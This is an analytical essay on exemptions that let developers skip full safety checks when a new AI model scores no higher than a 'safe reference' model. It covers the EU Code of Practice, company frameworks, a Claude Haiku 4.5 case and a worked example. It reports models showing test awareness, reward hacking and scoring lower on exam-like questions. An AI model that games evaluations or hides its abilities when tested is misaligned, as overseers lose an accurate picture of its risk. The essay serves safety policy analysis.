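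GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, with a promise to pause if the company could not put them in place. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained and no longer gives a fixed list of controls for future models. This leaves more room to argue from a comparison with an earlier model.

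The argument that an equal score justifies lighter safety checks can start from either of two premises. One is that the earlier model is safe, so a model with no more ability is safe too. The other is that people already have access to the earlier model's abilities, so a similar model adds little harm.

### The EU's comparison rule

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, uses both premises. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The chapter exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can download a more capable model, safe or not, since stealing the weaker one would give a thief little that is new.

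The chapter's Appendix 2 starts from the premise that the earlier model is safe. It applies to one risk at a time, and every developer must consider at least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for one of these risks if three things are true.

- The model went on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
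- The developer knows enough about the model. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

A new model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" on three conditions.

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore a minor gain in capability that does not materially raise the risk.
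3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in architecture, capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The second condition limits only how high a new model can score relative to its reference. A model that scores 20 points lower passes easily, even though the two would not be a matched pair, which requires close scores. The benchmarks can be lightweight, but the developer must run them under the chapter's evaluation rules, which require elicitation at least as good as a likely misuser could achieve.

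Developers must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in their knowledge of the reference, but the Code doesn't set a number. One reasonable approach is a one-sided equivalence test, which only has to rule out that the new model is better by a set margin, such as 5 points. Suppose the new model scores 2 points lower than its reference. If sampling error could add up to 4 points, the new model is at most 2 points better, so it passes. On a shorter test, where sampling error could add up to 8 points, it could be 6 points better, so it fails.

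If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the new model in the meantime, although other parts of the Code may require this if the risk is no longer acceptable.

Risk could also increase gradually through a chain of comparisons. If each of five successive models scored 2 points above the one before, every step might look negligible, but the fifth would be 10 points above the original reference. The Code arguably prevents this, since a model that skipped parts of the full assessment has not completed it and so should not become a reference. Comparing every new model with the original reference would remove any doubt.

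A more obvious weakness is that models predating the Code can become references without going through its assessment, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think their risk is unacceptable.

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on July 10, 2025, and is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. The source lists no later revision. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

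### What the exemption removes

A model that counts as similarly safe or safer gets four kinds of relief.

- The developer does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk.
- After release, the developer does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning or the version with the fewest safeguards.
- The developer does not have to publish a summary of the model's safety report. If all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.
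- The developer can skip the six-monthly update of the safety report, if the model qualifies for every risk that the developer has identified.

The developer still has to analyse the model's risks, run internal tests, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also justify the exemption in its report to the AI Office, which can then check the reasoning. But outside researchers lose their guaranteed access and the public summary, which would help them find a difference the developer missed.

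### Company rules

Anthropic's version 3.4 has no formal reference model, but how soon a new model gets its own analysis still depends on how it compares with earlier models. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models, and it can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

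An equally capable model would not trigger that analysis, even if it were more deceptive. The problem would be left to the next Risk Report, although Anthropic might find it earlier in its ordinary pre-release tests. The trigger is broader for models that Anthropic uses only internally. It depends on the risk from misalignment or automated research, so a model more prone to misaligned behavior could trigger the analysis without being more capable.

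Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely on the company's experience with earlier models. It notes that this argument is limited because capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Under this rule, as under Anthropic's trigger for public models, a version with the same scores but weaker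 safeguards might not need a new assessment.

Anthropic and OpenAI also allow the argument that rival models already pose a similar risk. If this argument plays a major role in an Anthropic decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Matching a rival's score shows at most that a model adds little to the existing danger, which may already be high.

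### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws classify models by the amount of computation used in training instead of by a score. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations.

Two models with equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. At six operations per active parameter per training token, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. Training a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters but only 30 billion active ones on the same amount of text takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is well below it. If the two had equal scores, the legal presumption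 of systemic risk would apply only to the first, although the second has ten times as many parameters.

Compute thresholds have advantages over test scores because a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test. But as training improves, models need less computation to reach the same capability. The least computation used to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about fiftyfold, so a model trained today with less than 10^25 operations may be more capable than an older one trained with more. Training computation also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers, so the thresholds miss gains from longer reasoning.

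The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of post-training improvements. Version 3.4 has no such number.

EU law combines the two approaches. Computation normally determines which models the safety chapter covers, and Appendix 2 then reduces the work required for some of them. The chapter doesn't apply to a small model below the computation threshold, even if it performs as well as a large model that needs full assessment, unless the Commission designates the small model as a systemic risk.

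### Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic's decision on Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 shows how a developer uses such a comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company had released its two most recent models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3, which is stricter than ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller model class, so testers only checked whether they could rule out the need for ASL-3. They compared it mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which the company had released under ASL-2 in May 2025.

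| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Biological sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-order screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Hard software problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
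| Security challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 score nearly the same on the software problems Anthropic used to test for autonomy, and both are below the 50% threshold. But Haiku 4.5 was tested on only 45 problems and Sonnet 4 on only 42, so the 95% interval for the gap could be as wide as ±20 points. Anthropic did not set in advance how large a gap would still count as equal, and neither model's parameter count is public, so this is only a loose example of a matched pair.

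The biology results vary more. Anthropic counts Haiku 4.5 as clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five evaluations, but the gaps on the first three rows and the virology questions are only 2 to 5 points. The large gap is on the second long virology task. Haiku 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4 on the first long task, mostly because of its sequence design. Anthropic argues that Haiku 4.5's poor sequence design on the second task shows that this ability is not robust. Two tasks are weak evidence for this, but Haiku 4.5 also scored below Opus 4.1 on the first task and below Sonnet 4 on every test for the higher ASL-4 safety level.

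Anthropic made this decision under its own policy, and Haiku 4.5 would have had trouble meeting the Code's second condition. Sonnet 4 could have been a reference model because it went on the market before the Code's publication. But Haiku 4.5 scored 9, 16 and 10 points higher on three of the rows, so Anthropic could not have claimed equal scores and would have had to argue that the gains did not materially increase the risk.

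The ASL-2 decision relied on automated tests alone. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants, no sessions with expert attackers and no pre-release testing with governments, which it had done for earlier models. As a precaution, it tested several versions of the model, including some trained to help without refusing, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most of the tests. This gives a better estimate of the most the model can do than testing only the released version would.

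The company compared Haiku 4.5's alignment with that of a different model, Sonnet 4.5. An automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better overall across 830 transcripts. But in about 9% of them its output included explicit suspicion of a test, and such suspicion largely invalidated a separate set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime.

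Anthropic judged it very unlikely that this awareness was hiding urgent problems. It cited the results of an internal audit of Sonnet 4.5, that model's good behaviour in use, and Haiku 4.5's more limited abilities. Anthropic did not examine Haiku 4.5's internals, so the first two reasons depend on the models being alike inside, which it inferred from their similar behaviour. That inference is weaker than the capability case, although the two models came from the same developer within weeks of each other and probably shared much of their training.

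Similar average rates of reward hacking can hide differences between models. Reward hacking means passing a task's checks by a shortcut, such as writing code that only works for the visible tests. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had about the same average rate, but on coding problems chosen to tempt them, Haiku 4.5 took shortcuts on 6% and Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. On impossible tasks, Haiku 4.5's rate was 30% and Sonnet 4.5's was 53%.

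### Comparisons from 2026

Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 but did not use it to justify lighter checks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) reports that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, and outside evaluators still tested it.

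Those tests were worth running because models with similar capability behaved differently. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an extreme example of equal capability with unequal risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and only vetted users get direct access. Because the underlying model is the same, comparing their internals could not show which one is safe to release to everyone.

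A model's size class is a poor reason for lighter testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports a score of 1,620 on GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5 a year earlier and 1,840 for the larger Sonnet 5.5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 is also better at finding software vulnerabilities. A rule that allowed lighter testing for small models because Haiku 4.5 was weak would have been out of date within a year.

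### Arguments for and against the exemption

The case for lighter checks is that evaluators' time is limited. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Anthropic alone released at least three models between September 1 and October 7, 2026. Giving every release the same scrutiny would leave less time for each. Anthropic said it did not examine Haiku 4.5's internals because it wanted to keep its interpretability researchers on its most capable models. The argument works only if developers spend the saved time on riskier models, which Appendix 2 does not require.

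The main objection is that a "no known difference" standard rewards developers for not looking for differences. Suppose one developer attacks and fine-tunes both models, and finds that a few hours of fine-tuning removes the new model's refusals but not the reference model's. That developer now knows of a difference and may lose the exemption. Another developer with the same two models runs only the benchmarks and keeps the exemption.

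The Code partly protects against this by requiring developers to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to set a safety margin that allows for missing information. But developers largely decide how much testing is enough, and the exemption keeps out the independent evaluators who might question that decision. A short list of required comparisons would help, such as scores after the same fine-tuning, success rates for the same attacks, and responses to harmful requests that do not look like tests. These would cost far less than a full assessment, and developers could no longer qualify for the exemption without running them.

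The reference model's distance from the threshold also matters. Even a fairly large error in the comparison does no harm if the reference is far below the threshold, but when it is just below, a small error could mean the new model is over it. Appendix 2 allows the same lighter checks in both cases. Anthropic handled this better in its Haiku 4.5 decision by also checking the model directly against the ASL-3 thresholds.

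### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has a large model, B, that qualifies as a safe reference for biological risk, and a new small model, A. Each answers 100 of the same 200 hazardous-knowledge questions correctly. The developer wants to skip outside evaluation of A.

Equal scores alone do not justify lighter safety checks. If we ignore that both models answered the same questions, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±10 points. The developer only needs to show that A is not better, but the one-sided limit still allows A to be about 8 points better. If the models disagree on only 40 of the 200 questions, a paired comparison lowers that limit to about 5 points. Lowering it to 2 points at the same rate of disagreement would take about 1,350 questions.

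Suppose a longer test meets that standard and A qualifies for the exemption, but the developer later finds a difference between the two models. A plausible way for that difference to cause greater harm is enough reason to end the exemption. The developer does not need proof that A is more dangerous, because A would only return to the full assessment, not be banned.

Four findings should end the exemption.

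- **Hidden ability.** After the same fine-tuning, A scores 62% on the 200 questions and B scores 51%. Someone who misuses the model could fine-tune it too.
- **Strength on the critical step.** A and B have equal totals, but on the 40 questions about the hardest practical step, A gets 80% and B gets 40%. Even with so few questions, the gap is probably at least 20 points.
- **Recognising the test.** A scores 50% when the questions look like an exam and 65% when they come up in ordinary work, while B scores about 50% both ways. The original match underestimated what A can do.
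- **A different kind of release.** The developer plans to let anyone download A, which is small enough to run on a home computer, but B runs only on the developer's servers. Users could remove A's safeguards, and nobody could monitor them or withdraw the model.

Other findings matter only under certain conditions.

| Finding | When it should end the exemption |
|---|---|
| Attacks get past A's refusals far more often than B's | If B's risk was acceptable only because of its refusals, and not because B knew too little to help |
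| A finds more correct answers in repeated attempts | If users can tell which attempt is correct, as they often can with attack code |
| A's written reasoning reveals less | If the developer relies on reading it to control the risk in question, which is more likely for loss of control than for biological weapons |
| A has a feature that B lacks | If disabling the feature changes A's answers to hazardous questions |
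| A's representations differ from B's by more than the seed baseline | If a safeguard that reads B's representations fails on A |

The developer can keep the exemption if it learns only that A has fewer parameters, took less computation to train, adds numbers by a different algorithm or knows less about museums. It can also keep the exemption if A and B miss different questions but neither is stronger on any dangerous topic. With only 40 questions on a topic, though, the test could easily miss a 10-point gap, so the developer should add questions on the most dangerous topics before concluding that neither model is stronger.
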